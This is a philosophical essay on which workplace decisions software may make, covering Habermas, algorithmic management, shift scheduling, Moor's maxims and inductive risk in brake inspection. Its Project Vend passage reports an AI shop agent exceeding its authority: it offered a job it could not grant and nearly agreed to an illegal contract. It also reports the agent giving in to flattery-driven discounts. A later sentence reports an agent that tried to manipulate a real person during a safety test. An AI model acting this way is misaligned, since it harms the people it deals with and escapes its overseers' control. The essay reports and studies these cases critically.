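When a conveyor belt jams in a warehouse, a program can send a pallet round by another belt. The program needs only what any other control loop needs, with a map of the belts as its model, and it addresses nobody. If it chooses badly, the pallet gets stuck. This is work in Habermas's sense, and a machine can do all of it. The act may become partly social if the new route delays a hospital's order so that a supermarket's can go first. But the hospital's complaint would then be about the priority, not the quality of the route.

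Promising a delivery date is harder, although it looks like forecasting. Suppose the program calculates a 95% chance that each pallet will arrive by Thursday. If such estimates are accurate, about one pallet in twenty will be late, and the late pallets will not show that the forecasts were wrong. But if the firm promised Thursday each time, it has broken about one promise in twenty and owes those customers something. A forecaster may also revise a date when new data come in, but a firm that has promised a date has given the customer a claim to delivery, and only the customer can release the firm from it.

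A promise therefore requires an agent that can bind itself, has the authority to do so, and can be held to its word later. An ordering system does not meet these conditions in its own right, but the firm does. When the system displays "guaranteed by Thursday", the firm has made a promise through it, as it might through a printed catalogue. No employee needs to have formed an intention about this particular pallet. The customer relies on the firm to deliver or pay, and hardly cares what went on inside the system. Spreen (2023), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, makes a similar point about a train. If an algorithm drove it, the passengers could still work or watch films, and if the train stopped on the line they would still complain about the railway company.

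Suppose the pallet arrives four days late and the firm messages the customer, "We are sorry." To apologise, an agent must acknowledge what happened, accept that it was wrong and that they bear some responsibility, regret it, and mean to do better. The firm can use a program to do part of this, by admitting the delay, refunding the delivery charge and changing its schedule. But the message loses some of its value if the customer learns that nobody at the firm knew about his pallet, whereas a promise would have been just as good to him if nobody had known about it. Anyone could have handed over the refund, which is a product, but the apology is closer to praxis because part of it is somebody facing what they did.

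Firms sent hollow apologies long before they had computers, often in the name of a manager who had not read the letter, so the words of an apology do not guarantee a real one from a human sender either. But the customer could write back to the manager, who might then look into the case and apologise properly. Whether a program can do that depends on whether it can feel regret, which is much less certain than its ability to send a refund. The machine can reroute the pallet by itself, and it can convey a promise for a firm that will honour it, but an apology may need a person even when the rest of the transaction works without one.

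### Norms inside work and technology

The distinction between work and interaction has critics within Habermas's own tradition, the critical theory of the Frankfurt School. Axel Honneth objects that Habermas reduced labour to control over natural processes and left out the expressive and character-forming elements that the young Marx had included. According to Boston's *New Directions for a Critical Theory of Work* (2018), Honneth proposed in 1980 to restore the normative significance of work by reconstructing Marx's critique of capitalist production. A skilled packer may take pride in a well-loaded lorry and resent a system that dictates every movement, even if the lorry leaves on time. Her resentment would have no basis if technical success were all that mattered in work.

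Honneth also rejects the picture of society that he thinks the distinction led to, in which one sphere contains strategic action without norms and another contains everyday communication without power. Real workplaces and families do not divide this way. The drivers at the loading bay have a norm about queuing, and the foreman who enforces it has power over them. Honneth would explain social development through struggles between groups over how to interpret norms and distribute power.

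The philosopher Andrew Feenberg extends the criticism to technology. In *Marcuse or Habermas* (1996), he defends an idea of Herbert Marcuse, whom Habermas had attacked in his 1968 essay. Efficiency is the ratio of outputs to inputs, and this definition seems to hold in any society. But the definition doesn't determine what counts as an input, an output or waste, so somebody must decide that before applying it. Suppose one warehouse layout handles 1,200 pallets a day with 100 hours of paid work, and another handles 1,300 with the same hours. The second looks more efficient, at 13 pallets an hour against 12. But if it also makes lorry drivers wait at the gate for a total of 20 unpaid hours, and those hours count as an input, its figure falls to about 10.8, below that of the first layout.

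Feenberg finds norms even in disputes about whether a device will work. His example in *Modernity Theory and Technology Studies* is the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Several engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol feared that the rubber rings sealing the sections of the launcher would perform badly in the cold. Managers overruled them, and the launch ended in disaster. The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch argued that the decision had been reasonable at the time, since the rings were one known problem among many and no solid evidence justified cancelling. Feenberg replies that the dispute could not be resolved because the technical community demanded figures and discounted what Roger Boisjoly, an experienced engineer, had seen himself. Feenberg concedes that he did not investigate the case independently, but his point does not depend on who was right. The engineers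 had to decide what kind of evidence was good enough, and they could not determine that by examining the rings.

Feenberg imagines defenders of Habermas replying that a principle can be stated in pure form even if no application ever matches it. On this view, technical rationality is a clear idea even though every actual machine serves somebody's interests, just as equality is a clear idea even though no society has fully achieved it. Feenberg finds this argument more persuasive in ethics than in technology. We can criticise an unequal law by appealing to equality, but we cannot criticise the warehouse layout by appealing to an abstract notion of efficiency, because that notion does not specify what to count.

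Oraldi offers a better defence. He thinks Habermas was wrong to equate technology with technical rationality, the choice of means to an end. If we separate the two, the general human interest in controlling the environment can coexist with particular interests, such as profit, that shape the devices people build. A conveyor belt's design may then reflect a decision about whose time matters, while whether the pallet reached the bay can remain a purely technical question. The same activity can therefore raise both technical and social questions. The launch of *Challenger* is a good example. The cold would affect the rings in a certain way whatever anyone agreed, but the engineers and managers had to settle by argument how much evidence to require.

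This weakens the idea that everything in a factory is technical and therefore suitable for a machine, but it leaves the argument about partners intact. If work involves norms, there are more occasions when someone may demand a justification, and a machine that cannot give one will fall short more often. Honneth and Feenberg therefore strengthen the case for human decisions, provided that the second premise is true.

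### Communication without a thinking partner

The sociologist Elena Esposito questions what communication requires. She builds on the theory of Niklas Luhmann, which Spreen summarises. For Luhmann, society consists of communications, and people's minds belong to its surroundings. Neither can exist without the other, but only society communicates, and no thought passes directly from one mind to another. Communication begins when a receiver distinguishes information from the act of uttering it. For example, a driver who reads "gate 4 closed" on a board learns that the gate is closed, and may also wonder who put up the notice and why. By distinguishing the notice's content from the act of posting it, he has understood a communication, even if he misjudges the sender's motive.

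This account can include machines. In 1993, Esposito argued that a computer can manipulate information without thinking. A computer still differs from a printed page, because its output may match nothing that anyone put in, and readers may be unable to trace it to a person or organisation that chose to communicate it. In later work on the internet, Spreen reports, she compared algorithms to a mirror in which each user sees the activity of all the others. A warehouse customer who asks a program about delays may thus learn something that no employee knows, because the program derived it from the movements of ten thousand other pallets. In *Artificial Communication* (2022), Esposito proposed replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "artificial communication", since such systems reproduce the ability to communicate rather than intelligence.

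A defender of Habermas can accept nearly all of this and reply that Esposito is addressing a different question. If the program tells the customer that the pallet is in Hamburg, he has learned something, and in Luhmann's sense the two have communicated. But they have not interacted in Habermas's sense, because that requires someone who takes responsibility for the statement. Spreen, who also works with Luhmann's theory, comes close to this position. He argues that accountability attaches to social roles and that machine processes cannot replace it. If the pallet turns out to be in Lisbon, the customer will want an explanation from the firm, however useful the program has been.

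Still, Esposito's account removes one common reason for the second premise, that machines cannot communicate because they do not think. People routinely deal with one another without knowing what the other thinks, and institutions exchange binding letters although they have no minds. A defender of the premise must therefore show that machines lack something else that a communication partner needs. The obvious candidate is the ability to answer for what they say.

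### What language models change

The second premise was easy to show until recently, because a customer who asked a delivery program why his pallet was late got no reply, or the same notice again. A conversational language model can give a reason, accept a correction, argue about whether the delay was the firm's fault and apologise in suitable words. If raising and answering claims means producing such replies, the premise is now false for many exchanges, and anyone who wants to defend it has to explain what the replies lack.

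Habermas's three claims help to locate the gap. On truth, a model with access to the tracking data can check where the pallet is and withdraw a mistaken statement, which is much of what one expects from a clerk. On rightness, it can cite the firm's terms and discuss whether they are fair, but it can commit the firm only if the firm has authorised it. Sincerity is difficult because the model may write "I am sorry" only because such words usually follow a complaint, and its fluency does not show that it regrets anything. Its explanations of its own conduct raise a similar doubt, since a plausible reason may not be what produced the earlier reply. This doubt alone does not distinguish the model from people. Weber warned that people's conscious motives can hide their real ones even from themselves, so even honest self-analysis has limited value.

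What happens after a breach gives the premise better support. If a clerk breaks a promise, her colleagues reproach her, and she may defend herself, feel ashamed or lose their trust, whereas if a language model promises a refund that never arrives, the firm changes its instructions, retrains it or switches it off. In Habermas's terms, people treat the clerk's conduct as a violation of a norm and the model's as a technical failure. A functionalist might reply that reproach, too, is just a way of changing behaviour, and that a model with a lasting memory and a reputation to lose could respond to it much as the clerk does. This is a fair challenge to any claim that machines could never be partners. It is weaker for a model that starts each conversation afresh, because when a customer returns a week later to complain, the firm's records may be all that remains of the party that made the promise.

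Language models also make strategic action easier to disguise. Suppose a firm has its model send two versions of an apology, each to 10,000 customers. Of those who receive the first version, 6% claim compensation, compared with 4% for the second, so the firm adopts the second. Customers take the message as an attempt to put things right, but the firm chose it for its effect, as an engineer chooses a valve setting. Firms have long chosen call-centre scripts in the same way. But an employee reading from a script may realise that a caller has a serious grievance and put the script aside. The model will do so only if its training or instructions allow it, and a firm that judges its apologies by how few people claim compensation has a reason not to allow it.

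## Operational decisions that are also decisions about people

When a factory plans its shifts by computer, the same calculation determines how long the machines stand idle and who works at night. Idle time is a technical matter, but night work affects an employee's sleep, health and family, and she may want to know why she has to do it.

### A shift schedule

Suppose a packaging line runs around the clock from Monday to Friday, with one operator on each shift. Now and then it jams and stands idle until the operator clears it. A mechanic can help during the day, but at night the operator works alone, so skill matters more. From past records, the firm estimates how many minutes a day the line will stand idle, depending on who takes which shift:

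| Operator | Early | Late | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| Ben | 18 | 25 | 45 |
| Carla | 22 | 20 | 50 |

The scheduling program minimises

J = Σ t(w, s) × x(w, s)

where t(w, s) is the expected idle time when worker w takes shift s, and x(w, s) is 1 if the program gives that worker that shift and 0 if it does not. The constraints are that every shift has one operator and every operator has one shift a day. This leaves six possible arrangements. The best has Ben on the early shift, Carla on the late shift and Anna at night, for a total of 18 + 20 + 25 = 63 minutes. With Ben at night the total is at least 85 minutes, and with Carla at night at least 90. The estimates are the same the next day, so the program chooses the same arrangement again, and Anna, who has a six-year-old at home, works every night.

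The formula leaves out the nights Anna has already worked, her child, the health effects of night work, and whether she agreed. Even the idle times are partly a result of the schedule. Anna gets more practice at clearing jams alone, so her estimate improves, while nobody finds out whether Carla would get better at it.

The schedule is a correct technical decision about how to keep the line running, since no other arrangement has less idle time. It is also a decision that one employee, Anna, will work every night. If she complains, the figure of 63 minutes explains why the program chose her, but it doesn't justify asking this of her.

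The firm could change the objective function. Let a, b and c be the number of nights that Anna, Ben and Carla work in a month of 21 working days. The program could then minimise

J′ = idle minutes in the month + λ × (a² + b² + c²)

Squaring the numbers makes it expensive to pile nights on one person, and λ sets how expensive. The best schedules are:

| λ | Anna's nights | Ben's nights | Carla's nights | Idle minutes in the month |
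|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 1,323 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 1,563 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1,639 |
| 20 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1,666 |

Dividing the nights equally would reduce production by 343 minutes a month, which many managers would accept. But the same number of nights can be a greater burden for one operator than for another. Ben may like the night bonus, while Anna has to pay someone to sleep at her flat. The firm could ask the operators to rate each shift and put the ratings into the formula, but Carla would then have a reason to exaggerate, and somebody would have to decide whether a sick father counts for more than a football team. Better data would improve the schedule, but measurements of the packaging line cannot establish what share of nights is fair.

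### Software that manages

Scheduling is one part of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) traces the term to a 2015 article on how ride-hailing platforms oversee their drivers. It traces the practice further back, to bureaucracies, which have long sorted people by fixed procedures, and to Taylorism, which split work into routine steps. Some of the software simply applies if-then rules. In ordinary workplaces, algorithmic management software often supports a manager, while on the platforms it typically controls the work in real time with little human involvement.

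Estimates of how common algorithmic management is vary widely. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) presents a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, which the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms used at least one of 15 listed tools, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Workers gave much lower figures. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on telephone interviews with 70,316 people across the European Union in late 2024 and early 2025. It found that 24% of workers had their working time allocated automatically.

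The two surveys are compatible because they counted different things. The OECD counted firms, including those whose software only collects data about workers. A firm that records the hours of ten of its 500 employees would therefore count as a user, even if people make every decision. The worker survey gives a better idea of how many people receive instructions from software.

### From assigning work to dismissing workers

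Assigning work addresses people less directly than a manager's other tasks do, and much of it has agreed measures of success. One can check whether every shift has a qualified operator, whether orders leave on time and how long the machines stand idle. Anna objects that these measures leave out who gets the nights, the heavy loads and the rude customers. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's research service on the same interviews, states that software assigns tasks to 21% of workers in the EU and 40% in Poland.

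Software that sets the pace of work also determines how hard people have to work. Suppose a warehouse program raises the target from 100 items an hour to 110. Within a day, the firm can see whether output has risen and whether the packers make more mistakes. Back injuries can be measured too, but they may take years to appear, like the corrosion in the reactor vessel. Even with perfect data on injuries, the firm and its workers could disagree about how much effort is fair to expect for an hour's wage.

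Evaluation can look more objective than it is, because it produces a number. Suppose one packer handles 100 parcels an hour. Another handles 92 but spends some of her time helping three newcomers, each of whom packs five more parcels an hour as a result. A program that measures only parcels per person correctly ranks the first packer higher, by 100 to 92. If it credited the second packer with the 15 extra parcels, she would lead by 107 to 100. Unlike parcels packed, a colleague's value has no agreed measure. In Moor's terms the standard is fuzzy, so the firm needs to give reasons for its evaluation. Riso and colleagues note that fixed rules are relatively easy to audit. A score from a program that has learned its own patterns is harder to defend to the worker who receives it.

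In disciplinary cases, there is usually an agreed way to measure the facts but not to choose the response. A time clock can establish that a worker arrived eleven minutes late, but people can disagree about whether a cancelled train excuses her and whether a warning is proportionate after nine punctual years. Software can also punish workers without anyone calling it punishment. The Joint Research Centre mentions systems that cancel shifts based on performance scores. In the program, a cancellation is just another schedule change, but an hourly worker loses a day's pay.

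Firms seem to hesitate more as the decisions become more personal. In the four European countries, the OECD found that 69% of firms used tools to instruct workers and 67% used tools to monitor them, but only 35% used tools to evaluate them. American firms showed almost no such hesitation, with about 90% using each type of tool. Across all countries, 23% of firms used software to reward good performance and 14% used it to penalize poor performance. The OECD names regulation and workers' attitudes as possible reasons for the hesitation, so it need not reflect moral scruples.

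Dismissal affects the worker most directly, and Moor's example of the 20% layoff shows how little of the decision may be calculation. Suppose the firm has 200 employees, and the program sorts them by starting date and lists the 40 who joined last. Anyone with the personnel files can check the list. But management decided that the firm should shrink, that it should cut jobs rather than hours, and that the newest staff should go. If management had chosen output as the criterion, the same program would have listed other people. Even how to measure length of service is open to dispute, for instance whether a year of parental leave counts.

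Moor thought that whenever a computer makes a decision, people should ask what it is competent to do and how anyone has demonstrated that competence. This program is competent at sorting dates. When the spokesman says the computer decided on the layoff, he uses its reliability at sorting to give authority to a decision it did not make. Moor added that people who work directly with a computer may also accept its output too uncritically, so the managers themselves may come to believe that it decided on the layoff.

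In another version of the case, the program forecasts two years of orders, calculates that the firm needs 20% fewer people and sends the notices itself. The spokesman's statement would then be true, at least in Moor's broad sense of deciding. After two years the firm could check the forecast of orders, but it could not check how it would have fared if it had kept the 40 employees. Even an accurate forecast would not establish that the employees rather than the owners should bear the cost of the bad years.

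### What happens to the workers

Most of the evidence on working conditions comes from the same EU interviews. In Joint Research Centre working papers, researchers have since compared the effects of particular practices. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that workers under algorithmic management had less autonomy, fewer opportunities to take breaks and more stress. The links were strongest where software directed how people did their tasks and how fast they worked, and workers subject to several practices at once tended to fare worse.

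Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues likewise found more stress and less autonomy among the roughly 7% of workers whose employers track their location and use software to direct their work, mostly in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics. They found the same among the 2% who are subject to every form of monitoring and algorithmic management, but no significant harm among a further 9%, typically office workers, whose employers monitor their computer activity and use software to score their performance. Instructions were therefore associated with worse conditions than evaluation was, even though evaluation is more directly about the person. This may be because a packer feels the pace of work all day, while a bad score might arrive only once a month.

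Mariscal de Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) report in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* that the harm was almost entirely confined to central and eastern member states, while job quality in western ones was generally unaffected. They argue that labour market institutions explain the difference. This is plausible, because a strong works council could insist on rotating night shifts before the firm installs the program. It also fits with *Artificial intelligence in the practice of work* (Heinlein and Huchler, 2023), which says that firms can use AI to narrow or widen what workers may decide.

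All these findings are associations at one point in time. A warehouse that was already stressful may be more likely to buy software that sets the pace, and countries differ in their industries as well as their institutions. *Computer in command* (2024), an older survey by the European foundation FEPS and several Nordic think tanks, covered over 6,000 union members. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% experienced some form of algorithmic management, and they reported less autonomy, more work and more stress. This survey has the further limitation that union members may differ from other workers in their conditions and in their readiness to criticise them.

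There is much less evidence on accuracy. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought the tools had improved their own decisions, mainly because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. Nobody checked those decisions against results. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Nearly two-thirds of the managers using the tools had at least one concern, most often that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision (28%) or that they could not follow the software's logic (27%).

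These are managers' worries, not workers' complaints. To measure accuracy, a firm could have supervisors and software schedule the same warehouse in alternate months, then count the missed deliveries, false entries and justified complaints. This would work well for false entries but less well for dismissals, where the two sides may disagree about which complaints were justified.

### A shop run by a language model

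Profit is a clear measure of a shop's success, but the shopkeeper can earn it only by dealing with people. In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic had a version of its language model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. Staff of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, filled the shelves.

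Claudius was good at finding suppliers for products such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. It kept track of its stock, took up an employee's idea of accepting pre-orders, and refused requests for harmful goods. But the shop lost money. Some of the errors were unrelated to bargaining. The model quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15.

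Claudius also lost money by giving in to customers, who talked it into discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic's employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. On an item that cost the shop $8 and was priced at $10, this discount would have turned a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

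The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) went much better. The company used newer models, gave Claudius a customer database and a web browser, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. Anthropic also added a second agent, as chief executive, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, just as two safeguards in a plant can fail together if they rely on the same sensor.

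People could still mislead the improved shop's agents. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer, although it had no authority to hire and the pay of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a member of staff had become chief executive.

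Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because it had trained the models to be helpful, so that they did business like a friend who wants to be nice. Even with a tougher model, customers would soon learn which stories earn a discount, whereas a distillation column cannot learn how to influence its controller. Riso and colleagues describe the same behaviour among platform workers, some of whom fake their GPS position or reject orders strategically. Because people adapt in this way, past results are a weaker guide to future ones than in a chemical plant. Anthropic acknowledges that the second phase went better partly because its employees had grown tired of asking for deals.

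Andon Labs has since let agents make hiring decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that when a café run by one of them needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by telephone and made offers. At a shop in San Francisco, another agent hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay. An agent may complete all these steps and still choose badly, and nobody will see how the rejected applicants would have done.

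Agents can also put pressure on people. Shivam (2026) reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that, during a UK AI Security Institute test, an agent on a technical task tried to manipulate a real person outside the test.

### Arbitrary supervisors

Defenders of algorithmic management can reply that human supervisors have always scheduled and dismissed people arbitrarily. A foreman may give night shifts to workers he dislikes, or keep a friend and dismiss a better worker. Comparing software with an ideal manager would be unfair when the alternative is this foreman. The OECD also suggests that workers may benefit if decisions become more consistent and objective.

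Moor's method supports the comparison, since he asked how well computers decide relative to people. He used it against the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who held that computers are outsiders to human affairs and will always decide on grounds that no human being should accept. Moor answered that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may treat patients better than anyone in their own community. By the same reasoning, a program given information about Anna's child could draw up a better schedule than a foreman who has known her for ten years but holds a grudge or favors friends on the early shift.

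The reply is less convincing when "arbitrary" means lacking a good reason. A program that always gives the night shifts to whoever clears jams fastest is consistent, but Anna still has grounds for complaint. Consistency also spreads errors. If 4 of a company's 40 warehouse managers undervalue people who help their colleagues, workers in 4 warehouses suffer. If the company replaces all 40 managers with one program that has the same fault, workers in every warehouse suffer, and they can no longer avoid the problem by moving to another site.

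On the other hand, the company can find and correct the program's fault more easily than a foreman's. It can compare the scores across all 40 sites, change the formula and rerun last month's schedule to see who would have worked which nights. Nobody can rerun a foreman's month, and he may give a false account of his motives. This advantage depends on the company keeping records, letting someone examine them and having someone who will act on the findings. A company that bought the software to save on managers may no longer have such a person.

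The reply largely succeeds for assigning work. A program that assigns night shifts may well treat people better than many foremen do, and if it makes a mistake, the firm can usually change next week's schedule. For dismissals, human managers' bad record is a reason to demand better grounds from them, but it does not excuse using a program that cannot give any. A worker whose foreman dismissed her out of spite has a complaint against the foreman and the firm that let him do it. Replacing him with a program that ranks people by parcels per hour would remove the spite, but the firm would still owe her an explanation of why she should lose her job over that number.

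## The value choices inside technical decisions

A program that ranks workers by parcels per hour applies a criterion that somebody chose. This suggests a simple division of labour, in which people choose the goals and computers find the means. Moor ended up close to this view in 1979, after rejecting three stricter rules that he called "dubious maxims". He thought each was plausible at first but failed in some situations.

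### Three dubious maxims

The first maxim is that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. People enjoy deciding things for themselves, and Moor agreed that a computer that chose which shoe a person puts on first each morning would make that person's life worse, even if it chose competently. But other benefits can outweigh this pleasure and freedom, as in his example of the medical program that saves many lives.

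According to the second maxim, computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently. Moor replied that some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space flights, is so boring, time-consuming or dangerous that it would be better to spare people from it and accept somewhat worse decisions. This is convincing when the mistakes do little harm. But if an inspector breathes metal dust all day, and the camera that replaces him misses more faulty brakes than he did, someone has to weigh his health against drivers' safety.

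Moor found the third maxim, that computers should never make decisions humans cannot override, the most reasonable, but he offered a counter-example from traffic. If computers drove with far fewer deaths and injuries than people do, and accidents soared whenever a passenger overrode the computer, there would be a persuasive case for making overrides practically impossible. That case depends on overrides making driving more dangerous, and how well people override machines in practice is an empirical question.

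Moor argued that breaking each of the three maxims could have better consequences than keeping it. The maxims therefore fail as general rules, although he thought they pointed to important considerations. He proposed to treat computer decisions instrumentally, asking in each situation whether a computer would promote our goals and values better than a person would.

Moor exempted one kind of decision from this test, arguing that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or the priorities among them. His examples of basic goals were promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth and understanding. The usual counter-example, that the consequences would be better if a computer decided, does not work here because our basic values are the standard by which we judge what is better. By definition, there are no further goals by which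 to judge them. Moor concluded that, since we want computers to work for our ends, we would not let them put the welfare of computers above that of humans or treat inconsistency as a mark of good reasoning.

Moor did not think this prohibition would restrict computers very much, because people rarely decide to change their basic goals. That is plausible for a goal as general as promoting human life, but less so for priorities, which people set whenever they choose a speed limit or a hospital budget. Because Moor included priorities in the prohibition, it covers many more decisions than he suggested.

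### Johnson's reply

Moor concluded that computers should never choose human values and goals. The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2025), who disputes several of his arguments, replies in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that this is "not possible" because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined in computer decision making. Her reply could mean that nobody could keep the prohibition, since a computer can hardly decide anything important without settling some question of value. It could also mean that computers cannot choose values at all, which would leave nothing to prohibit.

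Johnson's earlier work lends some support to both ideas. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, define a value as something a person or group considers important. Social values are abstract, so people have to interpret them, and the interpretations change. For example, respect for persons had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to interpret it as requiring doctors to get patients' informed consent before experimenting on them.

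Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish AI as computational artefacts, such as algorithms, programs and robots, from AI as sociotechnical systems, which also include the people who design, supply, use and respond to those artefacts. They deny that anyone can embed values in the code. In their view, people attribute values to a system because of its effects, which result from the code together with human behaviour.

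Their main example is a study by Lambrecht and Tucker of how a social network distributed a job advertisement. The advertisement promoted careers in science and technology in deliberately gender-neutral wording, but fewer women than men saw it. The network auctioned each advertising space, choosing the winner mostly by bid but partly by how likely the user was to click. Sellers of consumer goods particularly want to reach young women, so advertising to them cost more. Suppose the employer bids 60 cents for any user, while a cosmetics firm bids 80 cents for a woman and 30 cents for a man. If the users are equally likely to click on either advertisement, women see the one for cosmetics and men see the one for jobs, even though the auction rule, that the highest bid wins, does not refer to sex.

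Neither the employer nor the algorithm decided that women should hear less about these jobs, so reserving the choice of goals for people would not have prevented this outcome. This is a serious problem for Moor's division of labour, because a means to one goal can affect other things that people value but nobody thought to list. People may still be able to keep the prohibition, because the network's managers can choose what the auction should maximise, check who sees which advertisements, and change the rule if they object to the result.

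A system's effects can also change while its code stays the same. Johnson and Verdicchio discuss the Iron Dome, an Israeli system that shoots down incoming missiles. Its designers might say that it embodies the value of defending Israeli lives, but if attackers find a tactic that defeats it and people die, it no longer has that effect. Reading the code is therefore a poor way to find out which values a system serves.

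If Johnson and Verdicchio are right that only people hold values, a machine cannot impose values of its own, but it can still settle a question of value that nobody asked. Philosophers of science noticed long before Moor wrote that this can happen even in a decision with only two possible answers.

### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid ethical judgements even when they are only trying to establish facts. His argument runs:

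1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.
5. Therefore scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. We demand far stronger evidence for the first because a mistake could kill someone. Philosophers call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

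In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey denied the first premise. He held that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is, and others can then decide what to do. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs to be surer of this than a vet about to inoculate a monkey, so no single verdict from the laboratory could suit both. If the laboratory reports a probability, each can combine it with their own view of what is at stake.

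Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 98% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. The more damaging objection is that value judgements may enter before anyone calculates a probability. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists must already weigh the risk of error when they classify their evidence. She cited research on the poison dioxin in which pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours.

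Jeffrey's reply does not apply to a machine that acts, whatever its merits for scientists. A laboratory can report a probability without acting on it, but an inspection system on a conveyor must pass or reject each part, and if it does nothing, the part goes to the customer. Its engineers must therefore set a threshold, the probability of a defect above which it rejects a part. They could have it display the probability instead, but then a person would be making the decision.

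### The price of a defective brake

Suppose a camera system inspects brake parts and estimates for each one the probability p that it is defective. Let C be the cost of scrapping a good part and L the loss from shipping a bad one. If the system scraps the part, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, since the firm wastes money only if the part was good. If the system ships the part, the expected cost is p × L. Scrapping is therefore cheaper when

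p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

With C = €40 and L = €20,000, the threshold is 40/20,040, or about 0.2%. If the firm counts only a €2,000 warranty claim as the loss, the threshold is 40/2,040, or about 2%. A part with a 0.5% chance of being defective is scrapped in the first case and goes onto a car in the second, although the photograph and the estimate are identical.

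The tenfold difference is a judgement about injury. To see what it contains, one can write the loss as

L = W + q × H

where W is the warranty claim, q the probability that a defective part injures somebody, and H the value placed on avoiding such an injury. If one defective part in a hundred causes a serious injury, and H is €1.8 million, then L is 2,000 + 18,000 = €20,000. Accident records can help to establish q. If it were one in a thousand, L would be only €3,800 and the threshold about 1%, so two people who disagree about the threshold may really disagree about the facts. But no accident record can establish H. A firm that counts only the warranty claim has set H to zero, or assumed that defective brakes never hurt anyone.

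The choice of threshold has visible effects on a day's production. Say the system inspects 10,000 parts and estimates a 0.01% chance of a defect for 9,000 of them, 0.5% for 900 and 10% for 100. If these estimates are accurate, the expected results are:

| Threshold | Loss L that it implies | Parts scrapped | Cost of good parts scrapped | Defective parts shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | €40 | 0 | €0 | 15.4 |
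| 2% | about €2,000 | 100 | €3,600 | 5.4 |
| 0.2% | about €20,000 | 1,000 | €39,420 | 0.9 |
| 0% | infinite | 10,000 | €399,384 | 0 |

An engineer who never thought about injuries might still have chosen the first row. A program that sorts things into two classes often picks the more probable one, which is the same as using a threshold of 50%. That threshold is correct under the formula only if L equals C, so the engineer has in effect treated a defective brake on the road as a loss of €40. Any threshold implies some ratio between the two losses, so leaving values out of the program does not make its decisions neutral.

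The firm could have a person check the doubtful parts. If a check costs €4 and always gives the right answer, the system should ship a part unchecked only when p × L is below €4. That means p must be below 0.02% if L is €20,000, or below 0.2% if L is €2,000. The same judgement about injury therefore also determines which parts the inspector sees, and the threshold again differs by a factor of ten.

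### Fixing the costs in advance

A defender of Moor can say that the brake example supports him. Choosing L is a normative decision because it weighs money against people's safety, and the firm can leave that choice to people. Once they have fixed C and L, the system only has to estimate p and compare it with the threshold, which is a technical decision with a clear standard. If the system gives a large number of parts a 0.1% probability of being defective, about one in a thousand should be defective, and the firm can check this by cutting some open.

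This answer is largely right. The machine even has an advantage over a human inspector, who also works to some threshold but may be unable to state it and may lower it towards the end of a shift. The firm can write down C and L, and a safety engineer or a court can dispute them. If Johnson means that no computer can make a decision without choosing its own values, the inspection system is a counter-example. But some value judgements remain on the machine's side of the division even after C and L are fixed.

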